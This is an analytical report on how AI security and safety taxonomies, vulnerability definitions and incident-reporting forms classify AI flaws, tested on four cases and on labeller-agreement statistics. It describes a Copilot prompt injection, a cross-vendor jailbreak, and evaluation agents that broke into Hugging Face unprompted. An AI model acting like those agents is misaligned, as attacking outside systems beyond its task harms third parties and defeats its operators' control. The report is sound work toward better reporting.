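OWASP presents these as security risks, yet several of them can occur without an attacker. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, even a legitimate user's input can be a prompt injection if it changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. Misinformation, seventh on the list, means false or unsupported output that is credible enough to influence a decision. The pharmacy's wrong dose fits this definition well. A security team using the OWASP list could therefore classify the dose as misinformation, while a team using the CVE definition would probably not count it as a vulnerability.

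AVID's taxonomy has three domains: security, ethics and performance. Physical safety, psychological safety and privacy are subcategories of performance, although NIST treats privacy as something an attacker violates. Misinformation comes under ethics. If a model invents a dose, the error could therefore come under ethics because the dose is false, or under performance because the dose is dangerous.

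Two other taxonomies classify cases by harm. AIAAIC's taxonomy (Abercrombie et al., 2024) lists nine kinds of harm, from physical injury to environmental damage. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out the approach of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which distinguishes tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as discrimination, and harm that has occurred from harm that could occur. Neither taxonomy helps much in describing how a system failed, because a patient who takes a double dose has the same injury whether the chatbot made up the dose or an attacker changed it.

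The MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks from many earlier frameworks, has two taxonomies that people can use together. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the cause was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy records the risk's subject. Because intent is recorded separately from subject, a labeller can call a privacy problem intentional or unintentional without changing its domain.

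The table gives the top-level categories. The OWASP list follows SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

| Taxonomy | What it sorts | Top-level categories |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Attacks, mainly by goal | Availability violations; integrity violations; privacy compromises; misuse violations (generative AI only); supply chain attacks |
| MITRE ATLAS (early 2026) | Steps in an attack, by tactic | Reconnaissance; resource development; initial access; AI model access; execution; persistence; privilege escalation; defence evasion; credential access; discovery; lateral movement; collection; AI attack staging; command and control; exfiltration; impact |
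| OWASP list (2026) | Risks to an application | Prompt injection; sensitive information disclosure; excessive agency; supply chain; poisoning of data and models; unbounded consumption; misinformation; exposure of hidden context; weaknesses in vectors and embeddings; improper handling of output |
| AVID | Problems, by broad domain | Security; ethics; performance |
| AIAAIC | Harms, by kind | Autonomy; physical; psychological; reputational; financial and business; human rights and civil liberties; societal and cultural; political and economic; environmental |
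| CSET | Harms, by kind and whether they have occurred | Tangible or intangible; actual or potential |
| MIT, causal | Risks, by cause | Entity; intent; timing |
| MIT, domain | Risks, by subject | Discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human–computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; AI system safety, failures and limitations |

Reporting forms differ in the same way. In the survey by Longpre and colleagues, Google's form sorts reports by type of flaw, Mozilla's 0DIN by the attacker's tactics, CISA by impact and the OECD by harm. The forms of CERT/CC, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC give reporters no taxonomy. But AIAAIC has its own harm taxonomy and the AI Incident Database refers to CSET's, so at those two someone has to choose the label after the report arrives.

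### Why the labels don't translate

A table of equivalents between two taxonomies works only if every case with a given label in one gets a single label in the other. Suppose a database holds 100 reports labelled "sensitive information disclosure" under the OWASP list. In 60 of them an attacker extracted the information, and in 40 the chatbot revealed it unprompted to an honest customer. Under NIST's taxonomy, the 60 are privacy compromises and the other 40 have no label, because they involved no attack. The OWASP label doesn't distinguish the two groups, so a researcher would have to read the reports to separate them.

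Translating from NIST to OWASP is no easier. NIST's privacy heading includes prompt injection, poisoned training data and attempts to find out whether a particular person's data was used in training. OWASP puts these in different categories. If the researcher assigned each privacy compromise to every OWASP category that might fit, she would count many compromises several times.

OWASP has expanded its mappings to NIST, ATLAS and MITRE's list of weaknesses. These should help people find advice about a problem they have identified. For example, a security team that recognises prompt injection can look up the related attack techniques in ATLAS. The mappings are much less useful for converting statistics from one taxonomy to another, because they can't supply facts that the original labeller didn't record.

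Cisco tried to cover security and safety in a single framework, but it still has two lists, one of technical threats (19 attacker objectives and 40 techniques) and one of 25 categories of harmful content. Each technique is listed under one objective, although Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a technique often serves several. Direct prompt injection, for example, is under "goal hijacking" even if the attacker wants to steal data. This keeps the numbering simple, but counting techniques by objective wouldn't reliably show what attackers wanted.

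Chang and colleagues also rated the existing frameworks. They judged that ATLAS and OWASP don't cover content safety and that NIST covers it partly, while they gave Cisco's own framework a "Yes" on all seven of their criteria. Cisco's rating of its own framework deserves some scepticism. The OWASP rating is also debatable unless "content safety" means only harmful or toxic material, because the previous OWASP list already included misinformation, in ninth place.

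### Four documented cases

In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a prompt injection vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can work with a company's email and documents. According to the public record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the vulnerability allowed an unauthorised attacker to disclose information over a network. The attack required no action by the victim. CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the vulnerability on 14 June.

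CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) describes two jailbreaks that worked on many companies' products with almost the same wording. It lists eight services affected by one of them, called Inception, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to the note, an attacker could obtain content on subjects such as weapons and malicious software. CERT/CC rates the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but says the risk is higher because they affect so many systems.

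*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the bromide poisoning of a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He became paranoid, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital. His doctors never saw the conversation, but when they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning.

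In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. No human attacker directed them to do it.

The next table applies the taxonomies to these cases. The labels are inferences from the published categories, and the organisations themselves might choose others.

| Taxonomy | Copilot | Inception | Bromide | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
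| NIST | Privacy compromise | Misuse violation | Outside its scope | No clear place |
| ATLAS | Several tactics, including exfiltration | Defence evasion and privilege escalation | Outside its scope | Unclear |
| OWASP | Prompt injection, or sensitive information disclosure | Prompt injection | Misinformation | Excessive agency |
| AVID | Security | Security | Performance or ethics | Security or performance |
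| AIAAIC | No known harm | No known harm | Physical and psychological | Depends on the losses |
| CSET | Potential harm | Potential harm | Actual, tangible harm | Depends on the losses |
| MIT, causal | Human, intentional | Human, intentional | AI, unintentional | AI, probably intentional |
| MIT, domain | Privacy and security | Malicious actors, or privacy and security | Misinformation, or human–computer interaction | AI system safety, failures and limitations |

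The Copilot vulnerability is the easiest case for the attack taxonomies, but even its OWASP label is debatable. Microsoft titles it "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", which fits sensitive information disclosure, but the description begins with "Ai command injection", which would probably lead a reader to choose prompt injection.

NIST and MITRE both describe adversaries who attack AI systems, but in the Hugging Face case the AI systems were the adversary. An analyst could still apply MITRE's ATLAS to parts of the break-in by treating a platform full of AI models as an AI-enabled target, but that would leave out the fact that AI systems carried out the attack. OWASP's excessive agency category fits better because it covers damaging actions that follow from a model's unexpected output. However, OWASP designed it for applications that companies deploy, and these agents were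 still being tested.

MIT's causal taxonomy handles the break-in best, because a labeller can choose both "AI" and "intentional". The repository (Slattery et al.) uses "intentional" for an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so the labeller doesn't have to decide whether an AI agent can be malicious. She does need some evidence that the agents expected to break in and didn't stumble into the system, and the agents' records might supply it.

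### The same cases under the definitions

The definitions produce sharper disagreements than the taxonomies because they determine whether a case counts at all. In the next table, "hazard" has the meaning given in ISO/IEC Guide 51, and "policy violation" refers to Longpre and colleagues' definition of a flaw. The last column applies the AI Act's definition of a serious incident as if each event had happened in the EU with the Act in force. A question mark means the answer depends on a disputed reading or a missing fact.

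| Case | CERT/CC vulnerability | CVE identifier | Safety hazard | Intent-based definition | Policy violation | EU serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Yes | Yes | No? | Security | Yes | No |
| Inception | Yes | No? | Yes? | Security? | Yes | No |
| Bromide | No? | No | Yes | Safety | Yes? | Yes? |
| Hugging Face | Yes? | ? | Yes? | ? | Yes | ? |

Among the yes-or-no columns, only the policy-violation column has a yes for all four cases, though one is doubtful, as expected of the broadest definition. That breadth is useful to someone who wants a single place to receive reports. It is no evidence that the definition is better for deciding which report a security team should open first, since all four cases are classified alike under it.

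#### Copilot

Copilot's only uncertain cell is the one for Guide 51. A leak of company email isn't an injury or damage to property, so the ability to cause such a leak is probably not a hazard. But if the email included the access codes for a chemical plant's safety system, someone could use them to cause an explosion, and a safety engineer might call the leak a source of harm.

The vulnerability in Copilot isn't a serious incident under the AI Act because nobody is known to have suffered any of the results the Act lists. If an attacker had used the same vulnerability to take every patient record from a hospital, the infringement of data protection law might have been large enough to count as one.

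#### Inception

CERT/CC treated Inception as a vulnerability, since it published a vulnerability note and called the services "vulnerable". Three months earlier, its *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) had described a "jailbreak vulnerability". A jailbreak breaks the developer's rules, and CERT/CC evidently accepts those rules as a security policy even when they concern dangerous content.

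DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, disagreed and told the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) that the problem was "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not "an architectural-level vulnerability". The report had apparently included what looked like DeepSeek's internal parameters and system prompt, but DeepSeek concluded that the model had made these up and that no information had leaked. DeepSeek's reasoning is close to the property criterion, because the company looked for a loss of confidentiality and didn't find one, while CERT/CC required only that a policy had been broken.

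The note's description names DeepSeek among the affected services, but its vendor section lists DeepSeek's status for Inception as "Not Affected". A researcher counting affected vendors would get a different total depending on which part of the page she used. None of the other six vendors in that section had sent a statement, so the note doesn't show whether they agreed with CERT/CC or DeepSeek.

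The note contains no CVE identifier, and the current CVE rules weigh against assigning one, because getting past an inherently imperfect detection technique usually doesn't count as a vulnerability. But the rules make an exception for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective, and a researcher could argue that eight companies' guardrails must be close to that if nearly identical wording defeats them all. She would then have to explain which product the CVE record should name and what its users should do about the problem.

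Whether Inception is a hazard depends on how much the jailbroken answers help someone do harm. Instructions for a weapon are a potential source of injury if they work, but much less so if they are wrong or already easy to find. Guide 51 includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, and misuse of a widely known jailbreak is easy to foresee, so Inception seems better classified as a hazard.

Classifying the case by intent gives an uncertain answer because the note describes the user as an attacker, but many people who try a jailbreak are only curious.

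#### The bromide poisoning

ChatGPT's tendency to suggest bromide without a warning is a hazard in the ordinary sense, and under an intent-based definition it is a safety problem because there was no attack. It almost certainly wouldn't receive a CVE identifier, since the answer gave no attacker any access. The CERT/CC cell has a question mark only because that definition includes implicit policies. People expect a chatbot not to recommend poison, but that expectation is hardly a *security* policy.

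It is hard to say which policy the chatbot broke. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the answer may have been accurate for a question about chemistry. A better complaint is that a chatbot should ask what the substitute is for, or warn that people shouldn't eat it. Most users would probably accept that as an implied policy, but without the conversation we can't be sure the man's question called for a warning. If he had said he was planning a diet, the violation would be clear. Under Cattell and colleagues' version, the result would also depend on whether the developer had documented the limitation.

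The man's three weeks in hospital easily meet the AI Act's requirement of serious harm to health. The Act accepts indirect causes, but it is uncertain whether ChatGPT's answer was one. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a malfunction counts as a cause if the harm probably wouldn't have happened without it. The man says he got the idea after consulting ChatGPT, and the doctors' test makes his account plausible, but he might also have read about bromide elsewhere. The developer could also argue that eating a chemical for three months was a wrong and unexpected use of the answer. Even if the event met the definition, the Act would require a report only if one of its reporting duties covered the chatbot or its model.

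#### The Hugging Face break-in

The flaw here could be whatever condition in Hugging Face's systems let the agents in, the OpenAI test environment that let them reach an outside company, or the agents' own behaviour, which nobody had asked for. The CERT/CC definition covers conditions and behaviours that allow a violation of a security policy, so it fits the first two. It fits the agents' behaviour less clearly, because that behaviour was the violation itself rather than something that allowed one.

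A CVE identifier could cover a specific software flaw that the agents exploited, if the flaw met the usual tests. It couldn't sensibly cover the agents' decision to attack, because the record would have to name an affected product and give its users information they could act on. Even after a company fixed the software, the same agents might attack something else.

Under Guide 51, the agents' tendency to break into computers is a hazard if it can lead to injury or to damage to property or the environment. A break-in at a model-sharing website may not cause such harm, but one at a hospital or a power station could. The tendency is therefore a hazard even if this event injured nobody.

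The intent-based definition is the hardest to apply to this case. Hugging Face's security staff effectively faced an attack, because the adversary chose targets and adapted, while OpenAI had an accident with its own system. Both descriptions are accurate. Applying the definition requires deciding whether an AI agent can have intent, and Lin and colleagues wrote mainly with human attackers in mind.

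Herbosch and Hennis disagree about whether the attack was a serious incident under EU law. This cell has a question mark because the voluntary code lists more harms than the Act does, so more facts about the attack might not settle the answer.

### How far labellers agree

The disagreements so far come from different definitions, but people can also reach different answers using the same one. In the Copilot record, for example, Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) both rated the vulnerability with version 3.1 of CVSS, the usual severity scale. Microsoft gave it 9.3 ("critical") and the NVD gave it 7.5 ("high"), according to GCVE.

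They agreed that an attack was easy, needed no privileges or action by the victim, and could do serious damage to confidentiality. They disagreed on two points. Microsoft said that the damage extended to components beyond the vulnerable one and that integrity also suffered slightly. The NVD said neither. The formula shows how much each choice mattered:

| Damage reaches other components? | Damage to integrity | Score |
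|---|---|---|
| No | None | 7.5 (NVD) |
| No | Low | 8.2 |
| Yes | None | 8.6 |
| Yes | Low | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

A score becomes critical at 9.0, so either change alone would have left the rating at "high". The judgement about where Copilot ends and the rest of a customer's data begins had the larger effect. The rating therefore depends on the answer to Bloomfield and Rushby's question, "What is the system?", even though everyone agrees that the problem is a security vulnerability.

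The label for the cause also changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies the weakness as command injection (CWE-77). The current record classifies it as CWE-74, a broader category for injection of any kind. Neither uses CWE-1427, which MITRE created for prompts built from outside text, so a researcher searching only for that entry would miss one of the best-known prompt injections.

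OWASP's 2026 list provides larger-scale evidence, but it compares experts' opinions with incident records. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 records, and automatic classifiers found 1,075 of them, about 14%, too vague to sort. Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first, though it wouldn't have made the top ten by number of incidents alone. Misinformation was among the most common risks in the records but ended up seventh. For sensitive information disclosure, the experts' views closely matched the records.

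OWASP says the gap exists because security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This may be true, but the records aren't enough to confirm it, because they would look the same if prompt injection were simply less dangerous than experts believe. The gap could also come from the labels. If an automatic classifier consistently misfiled cases like Copilot's under the information that leaked, many prompt injections would be in the records under another name.

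There doesn't seem to be a published figure for how often people agree on whether an AI incident is a matter of safety or security. Even a high figure could hide disagreement about which incidents are attacks. Suppose two people each sort the same 100 incidents into attacks and accidents, and each finds 10 attacks. If only 2 of those attacks are the same, they still agree on 84 of the 100 incidents (2 attacks and 82 accidents).

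But accidents are so common in this collection that the two would agree often even if they chose at random. With each calling 10% of incidents attacks, the expected agreement by chance is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Researchers commonly correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. The two people agreed on only 2 of the 18 incidents that at least one of them called an attack. A security team would therefore get a very different set of cases depending on whose labels it used.

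*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2024) reports that 196 users of the CVSS severity scale rated several common types of ordinary software vulnerability inconsistently. When 59 of them later rated the same vulnerabilities again, 68% gave a different severity rating from their own earlier one. CVSS users have a detailed standard and years of shared practice. People who label AI incidents have less of both, so they are unlikely to agree more.

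## How can the parties agree on shared terms?

The parties can start exchanging reports before they agree on definitions. Software security specialists gave vulnerabilities common names years before they had a common way to classify them. For AI flaws, the most promising approach is to record the same facts about each case and let each organisation apply its own definition to them. Nobody has yet shown how consistently people would record the facts.

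### Names before categories

In the late 1990s, staff at MITRE were trying to combine the results of the security tools that protected their own network, and they faced what Martin, Christey and Baker later called a "cacophony of naming methods". *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) describes a vulnerability from 1991 that let people get into NFS, a file-sharing system, by guessing the codes that identified files. One company's database called it "nfs-guess" and another's called it "NFS file handle guessing check". CERT/CC covered it, along with other vulnerabilities, in an advisory titled "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". Someone had to read all three descriptions to discover that they concerned the same problem.

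Nobody could count vulnerabilities reliably either. One tool ran 13 tests related to NFS, while a search of one database found 20 entries and a search of another found 4. Mann and Christey couldn't tell from these numbers how many NFS vulnerabilities existed.

Other specialists were working on detailed classifications, but Mann and Christey argued that a plain list should come first. They compared this to chemistry, where Antoine Lavoisier and his colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Dmitri Mendeleev published his periodic table. The early list was incomplete, but it let chemists talk about the same substances. A list of vulnerabilities would need only a unique name for each one and a description that distinguished it from the others. Each organisation could then link the name to its own data, such as a test that detects the vulnerability or a list of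 the computers it affects.

The list's developers kept to this limited aim. In *The nomenclature process in other fields* (1999), a message to the CVE review group, one participant wrote that "a taxonomy is more than we want to do", although the names still had to distinguish similar vulnerabilities. According to the CVE Program's *History*, the list opened to the public in September 1999 with 321 entries and a board of 19 members. By December 2000, 29 organisations had declared 43 products compatible with it.

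A detailed classification took longer. According to MITRE's *History* of its weakness list, the CVE team made rough groupings from the start, but these were too coarse for companies selling code-checking tools. In 2005 MITRE produced PLOVER, a document that sorted more than 1,500 real vulnerabilities, identified by their CVE names, into 290 types. A later draft of *PLOVER* (Christey, 2006) says its purpose was to spur progress in classification. The first Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) followed in 2006, combining this work with other lists, including the "19 Deadly Sins" of software security. MITRE added hardware weaknesses in 2020.

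This history is encouraging, but AI flaws are harder to list. Mann and Christey could take their first entries from tools and databases that already included much the same vulnerabilities. People have not similarly agreed that a chatbot's wrong dose belongs on a list. It is also unclear what a single entry would cover. Mann and Christey wanted entries more specific than a general type of mistake but broader than one fault in one program. For the pharmacy's chatbot, an entry could cover one invented dose, the chatbot's tendency to invent doses, or the same tendency in every language model. People would have to choose among these before a shared number meant the same thing to everyone.

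### Three routes to agreement

The most direct way is for everyone to adopt one definition, which would make totals from different countries comparable. But legislators would have to amend laws they have only just passed, and a definition that suits one purpose may not suit another. A vulnerability programme is meant to number problems that security teams can act on, while the OECD aims to track harm whatever its cause.

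Even if organisations adopted the same wording, they could apply it differently. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the software company Red Hat, defines an AI security vulnerability in nearly the same words as the CVE Program. But it says a model loses confidentiality if it gives out information that could cause widespread damage and isn't generally available. By that reading, a jailbreak that revealed an unpublished way to make a poison could be a vulnerability. A CVE numbering authority applying almost the same definition might conclude that someone had merely got past an imperfect filter rather than exploited a vulnerability.

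The parties could also keep their existing definitions and write tables that translate between them. MITRE did this for two of the older lists that contributed to CWE, publishing a document for each that matches its categories to CWE entries. If every list needed a table for every other, *n* lists would need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tables, so the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed would need 66. If each system translated only to and from one central list, 12 would be enough.

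Mann and Christey proposed a central list for this reason, while accepting that it could lose precision. They suggested recording whether an entry in one list equals an entry in another, includes it, or only overlaps with it. For example, CERT/CC's advisory includes the file-guessing vulnerability rather than equals it, because the advisory also covers other vulnerabilities. If A includes B and B includes C, then A includes C, but the same isn't true of overlaps. Suppose one database has a category for leaked records, the central list has one for attacks on chatbots, and another database has one for jailbreaks. The central category overlaps with both of the others, but it doesn't follow that any of the leaks involved a jailbreak.

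The parties' remaining option is to share facts instead of labels. Suppose the pharmacy records that its chatbot doubled a dose in answer to an ordinary question, that nobody had tried to manipulate it, and that a pharmacist caught the error before the customer took anything. This is a hazard under the OECD's definitions but not a critical safety incident under California law, and a CVE numbering authority would probably find no vulnerability. If the customer had taken the dose and bled, the OECD's label would change to "incident", but the other two classifications would probably stay the same.

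With this approach, each party can keep its own definition, and an organisation that later changes its definition can apply the new one to old records. But the recorded facts have to include whatever each definition depends on, and some of those facts require judgement. It is usually easy to establish whether a customer bled, but finding out whether an attacker could make the chatbot repeat the error may take days of testing.

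### What reporters and recipients wanted from FLARE-AI

After their survey, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a detailed reporting form intended to collect shared facts. Between June and August 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academic researchers and nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The others came from incident databases, vulnerability coordinators, bug bounty platforms, AI safety groups, and policy and standards bodies. Most commented on demonstrations or answered written questions, while security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found.

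People who report flaws wanted a short form, with an "unknown" option for questions that need specialist knowledge. People who receive reports wanted more detail. Some developers asked for the reporter's country, because their legal duties can depend on it, and for a way to identify the exact session in which the flaw appeared. Vulnerability coordinators wanted the form to work with CVE identifiers and CWE categories.

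Longpre and colleagues' compromise is a form with six required fields and up to 30 in total. Someone who reports an accidental wrong dose doesn't see the questions about an attacker's methods. Specialists can add technical detail that ordinary users can skip.

The consultation also exposed ambiguous wording in the form. An early version used "real-world" to distinguish incidents from flaws that hadn't yet caused harm, but coordinators found this confusing, so the form now refers to whether harm has already occurred. The heading "Policy violations" became "Potential policy violations" because it seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong. Academics also pointed out that a chatbot that flatters its users might do little harm to any one person but a lot to society, so the form has separate severity ratings for individuals and society.

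### Three opening questions

FLARE-AI accepts reports of flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.

If a reporter answers yes to the question about child sexual abuse material, the normal process stops, because possessing or sending the evidence may itself be a crime. The reporter instead gets guidance on which authorities to contact. Some of the experts suggested also allowing a separate report with the illegal material removed, but Longpre and colleagues chose to block these submissions entirely.

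The other two answers lead to one of four types of report. Longpre and colleagues don't spell out which answers lead to which type, but this is the natural reading:

| | Someone with bad intent could use it | No apparent malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | Security incident report | Real-world incident report |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability report | Hazard report |

The question about bad intent concerns what someone could do with the flaw, so the reporter doesn't have to guess anyone's motive. Reporters who answer yes get further questions, such as what access an attacker would need, but the report goes forward either way. If two people disagree about whether a poisoner could exploit the pharmacy's wrong dose, one will file a vulnerability report and the other a hazard report. A form that accepted only vulnerabilities would lose the hazard report.

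People can still answer the questions differently. Longpre and colleagues publish a sample report about an attack that recovered part of the weights of OpenAI models through the company's public interface. The report lists the extraction of secret information about the models as real-world harm, although the discovery came from testing. Another researcher could reasonably answer that no harm had occurred. On the natural reading of the four types, the flaw would then be classified as a vulnerability instead of a security incident.

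When the report is complete, the reporter can download it or send it to any of dozens of developers, coordinators and databases. The software suggests recipients based on the answers and can convert the report into formats that some of them use, including CERT/CC's. FLARE-AI therefore also relies on translation, but it translates a full set of answers instead of a single label. A recipient concerned only with the technical flaw can ignore the fields about harm.

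Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to FLARE-AI, but it is too early to know whether it improves reporting. The evidence so far comes mainly from the sessions with security researchers, which helped find confusing wording and missing options. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether people report more flaws, recipients sort reports faster, and organisations coordinate better. They also give no figures for how often two people describing the same flaw choose the same answers.

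### Other attempts

In Red Hat's proposal, Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest that security vulnerabilities keep receiving CVE identifiers, while a new neutral committee gives safety hazards separate "Common Flaws and Exposures" (CFE) numbers. If a developer rejected a report, the reporter could appeal to a panel like the one Cattell and colleagues proposed. Developers would also use a format called HEX to publish whether each hazard affects a given use of their model. For example, a hospital might learn that a hazard doesn't affect it because a guardrail is already in place.

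Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue that security flaws and safety hazards need different specialists, and that hazards change as society's expectations change. An answer that was acceptable when a company released its model may be offensive five years later, even though the model is the same. This is a good reason to review hazards differently, but somebody has to decide whether a problem is a hazard before it can get a CFE number. They acknowledge that reporters often can't tell the difference and that the two reporting systems may need to share fields. A prompt injection that makes a chatbot both leak records and give dangerous advice could get a separate number from each system.

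Their definition of a hazard also repeats Cattell and colleagues' definition of a flaw, so a developer could avoid a CFE number by documenting the problem.

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025) guides companies in voluntarily sharing information about AI-related security incidents and vulnerabilities. Because it is a cybersecurity document, it gives little help to a pharmacy whose chatbot gets a dose wrong for reasons unrelated to security.

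ISO and the IEC are working on a standard called *Data elements for reporting AI system incidents*, ISO/IEC 25870. The title suggests that it will define a shared set of facts to report, as the OECD's reporting form does. By June 2026 a working group had prepared a draft, but ISO still listed the project at an early stage.

A different committee is revising the security standards. ISO (2025) registered a revision of ISO/IEC 29147, on vulnerability disclosure, in October 2025. By June 2026, the comment period had closed on a working draft to replace ISO/IEC 30111, which covers how organisations process and fix reported vulnerabilities. ISO's summary of that draft doesn't mention AI. Because the AI committee handles incidents and the security committee handles vulnerabilities, ISO could ask for different facts about the same flaw unless the two committees compare their drafts.

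Longpre and colleagues also name ETSI as a body developing standards for reporting flaws, but they cite ISO's project and CISA's playbook rather than an ETSI document. ETSI's published requirements for AI security already call for a disclosure process, and ETSI could add a common set of fields to it.

### Would a broad form bury its recipients?

A form that accepts every kind of flaw could produce more reports than anyone can read. At the CVE Program's forum on 30 July 2026, some participants described a tenfold or greater increase in vulnerability reports as AI tools made it easier to find problems and write about them. They complained of duplicates, false alarms and burnout. Many reports now look professional even when they are wrong, so readers can no longer dismiss the wrong ones at a glance. The main bottleneck was deciding which reports were real and which mattered.

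The forum covered vulnerabilities that AI helps people find in all kinds of software, not flaws in AI systems. Its organisers treated the poll as a trial, and people struggling with too many reports may have been more likely to attend. The poll is still good evidence that a large increase in reports can overwhelm the people who check them.

It is weaker evidence for a narrow definition, because these teams already had one. The CVE Program covers only security vulnerabilities, but its participants were still receiving reports about ordinary bugs and nonexistent problems. A stricter definition won't stop a reporter who ignores the rules or lets a language model write the report. Checking the evidence might help more. One researcher at the forum, Jessy Ayala, described a tool called MINT that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist, then prepares a summary for a person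 to review.

FLARE-AI could also add to the burden by duplicating reports and tests. If 100 people each send a report to ten organisations, 1,000 reports arrive, and ten teams may test the same flaw. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that slightly reworded versions of one prompt could flood the system, and suggested software that recognises reports with similar meanings. Recipients could also accept only certain types of report. Letting one organisation test a flaw on behalf of the others would save more work, but the others would have to trust the result.

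Leaving AI to sort flaw reports on its own would be risky. Obinna Okeke told the CVE Program's forum that language models are better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing the exact CWE category for it. They often choose the right family but the wrong entry. A model might therefore suggest a few labels for a flaw report, while a person makes the final choice.

### Values, secrecy and missing countries

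Longpre and colleagues accept that their categories reflect particular views of risk that other people may dispute. Recording facts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because someone has to choose which facts to ask for. If a form had fields for injury and lost money but not for humiliation, a database built from it would make humiliation look rare. FLARE-AI's code is open, so other organisations can add or replace categories. But if they all do so separately, they will need translation tables again.

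Companies may also refuse to share reports that embarrass them or help a competitor. FLARE-AI partly avoids this by letting the reporter send the same report directly to everyone affected, though a recipient can still ignore it. Some bug bounty programmes also restrict what researchers may disclose, so they may be unable to send the report to others.

The CVE list faced a similar difficulty. Mann and Christey noted that companies held some of the most complete vulnerability databases under copyright, and that conflicts between commercial interests might require a neutral authority. A company could adopt the common names without giving away the rest of its database, which made the request easier to accept. Pressure later came from customers as well. According to the CVE Program, the US Defense Information Systems Agency ordered in 2004 that certain security products use CVE identifiers. Governments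 and hospitals could similarly refuse to buy AI products from companies that don't accept reports in a common format.

Another weakness of FLARE-AI is that most of the organisations consulted were North American or European. Longpre and colleagues find some reassurance in having drawn on frameworks with wider international approval, including from the 38 OECD countries. But that approval doesn't show that anyone in those countries has tried to report a flaw with this form. Plain questions may at least be easier to translate than the labels. Chinese, for example, has no single everyday word that separates "safety" from "security", but a translator can easily ask whether anyone has been hurt.

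### How to tell whether people agree

Organisations that adopt shared terms can test them by giving two teams the same reports. Suppose team A and team B each sort 100 reports into safety and security:

| | Team B: safety | Team B: security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A: safety | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Team A: security | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The teams agree on 45 + 35 = 80 reports. Team A calls half of the reports safety and team B calls 60% of them safety. By chance, both would say "safety" 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time and "security" 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time, which gives a chance agreement of 50%. Cohen's kappa is therefore

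κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

The two teams agree on 80 of the 100 reports, not 60. Chance would produce about 50 matches, and the teams matched on 30 of the remaining 50, which is 60%. They clearly share some understanding of the words, but a reporter would still have a one in five chance of sending a flaw that the teams classify differently.

The result is also uncertain because 100 reports is a small sample. If someone drew them at random from a much larger collection, an approximate 95% confidence interval for kappa would be 0.44 to 0.76. An organisation that changed its definitions and saw kappa rise from 0.6 to 0.65 would have little evidence that the change had helped.

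The 20 disputed reports are more useful than the score for deciding what to change. In 15 of them, team A says "security" and team B says "safety". Suppose 12 of these are jailbreaks, and both teams recorded that a user got past a filter and no data leaked. The teams then disagree only about the word. If team B accepted a rule that jailbreaks count as security, the teams would agree on 92 reports and kappa would rise to 0.84. The higher score would show that the teams now follow the same rule, but not that the rule is a good one.

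In the other eight reports, the teams might have recorded different facts. For example, one team might think an attacker could repeat a leak, while the other considers it a one-off accident. Someone would have to try to reproduce the leak, because a new definition wouldn't settle the disagreement.
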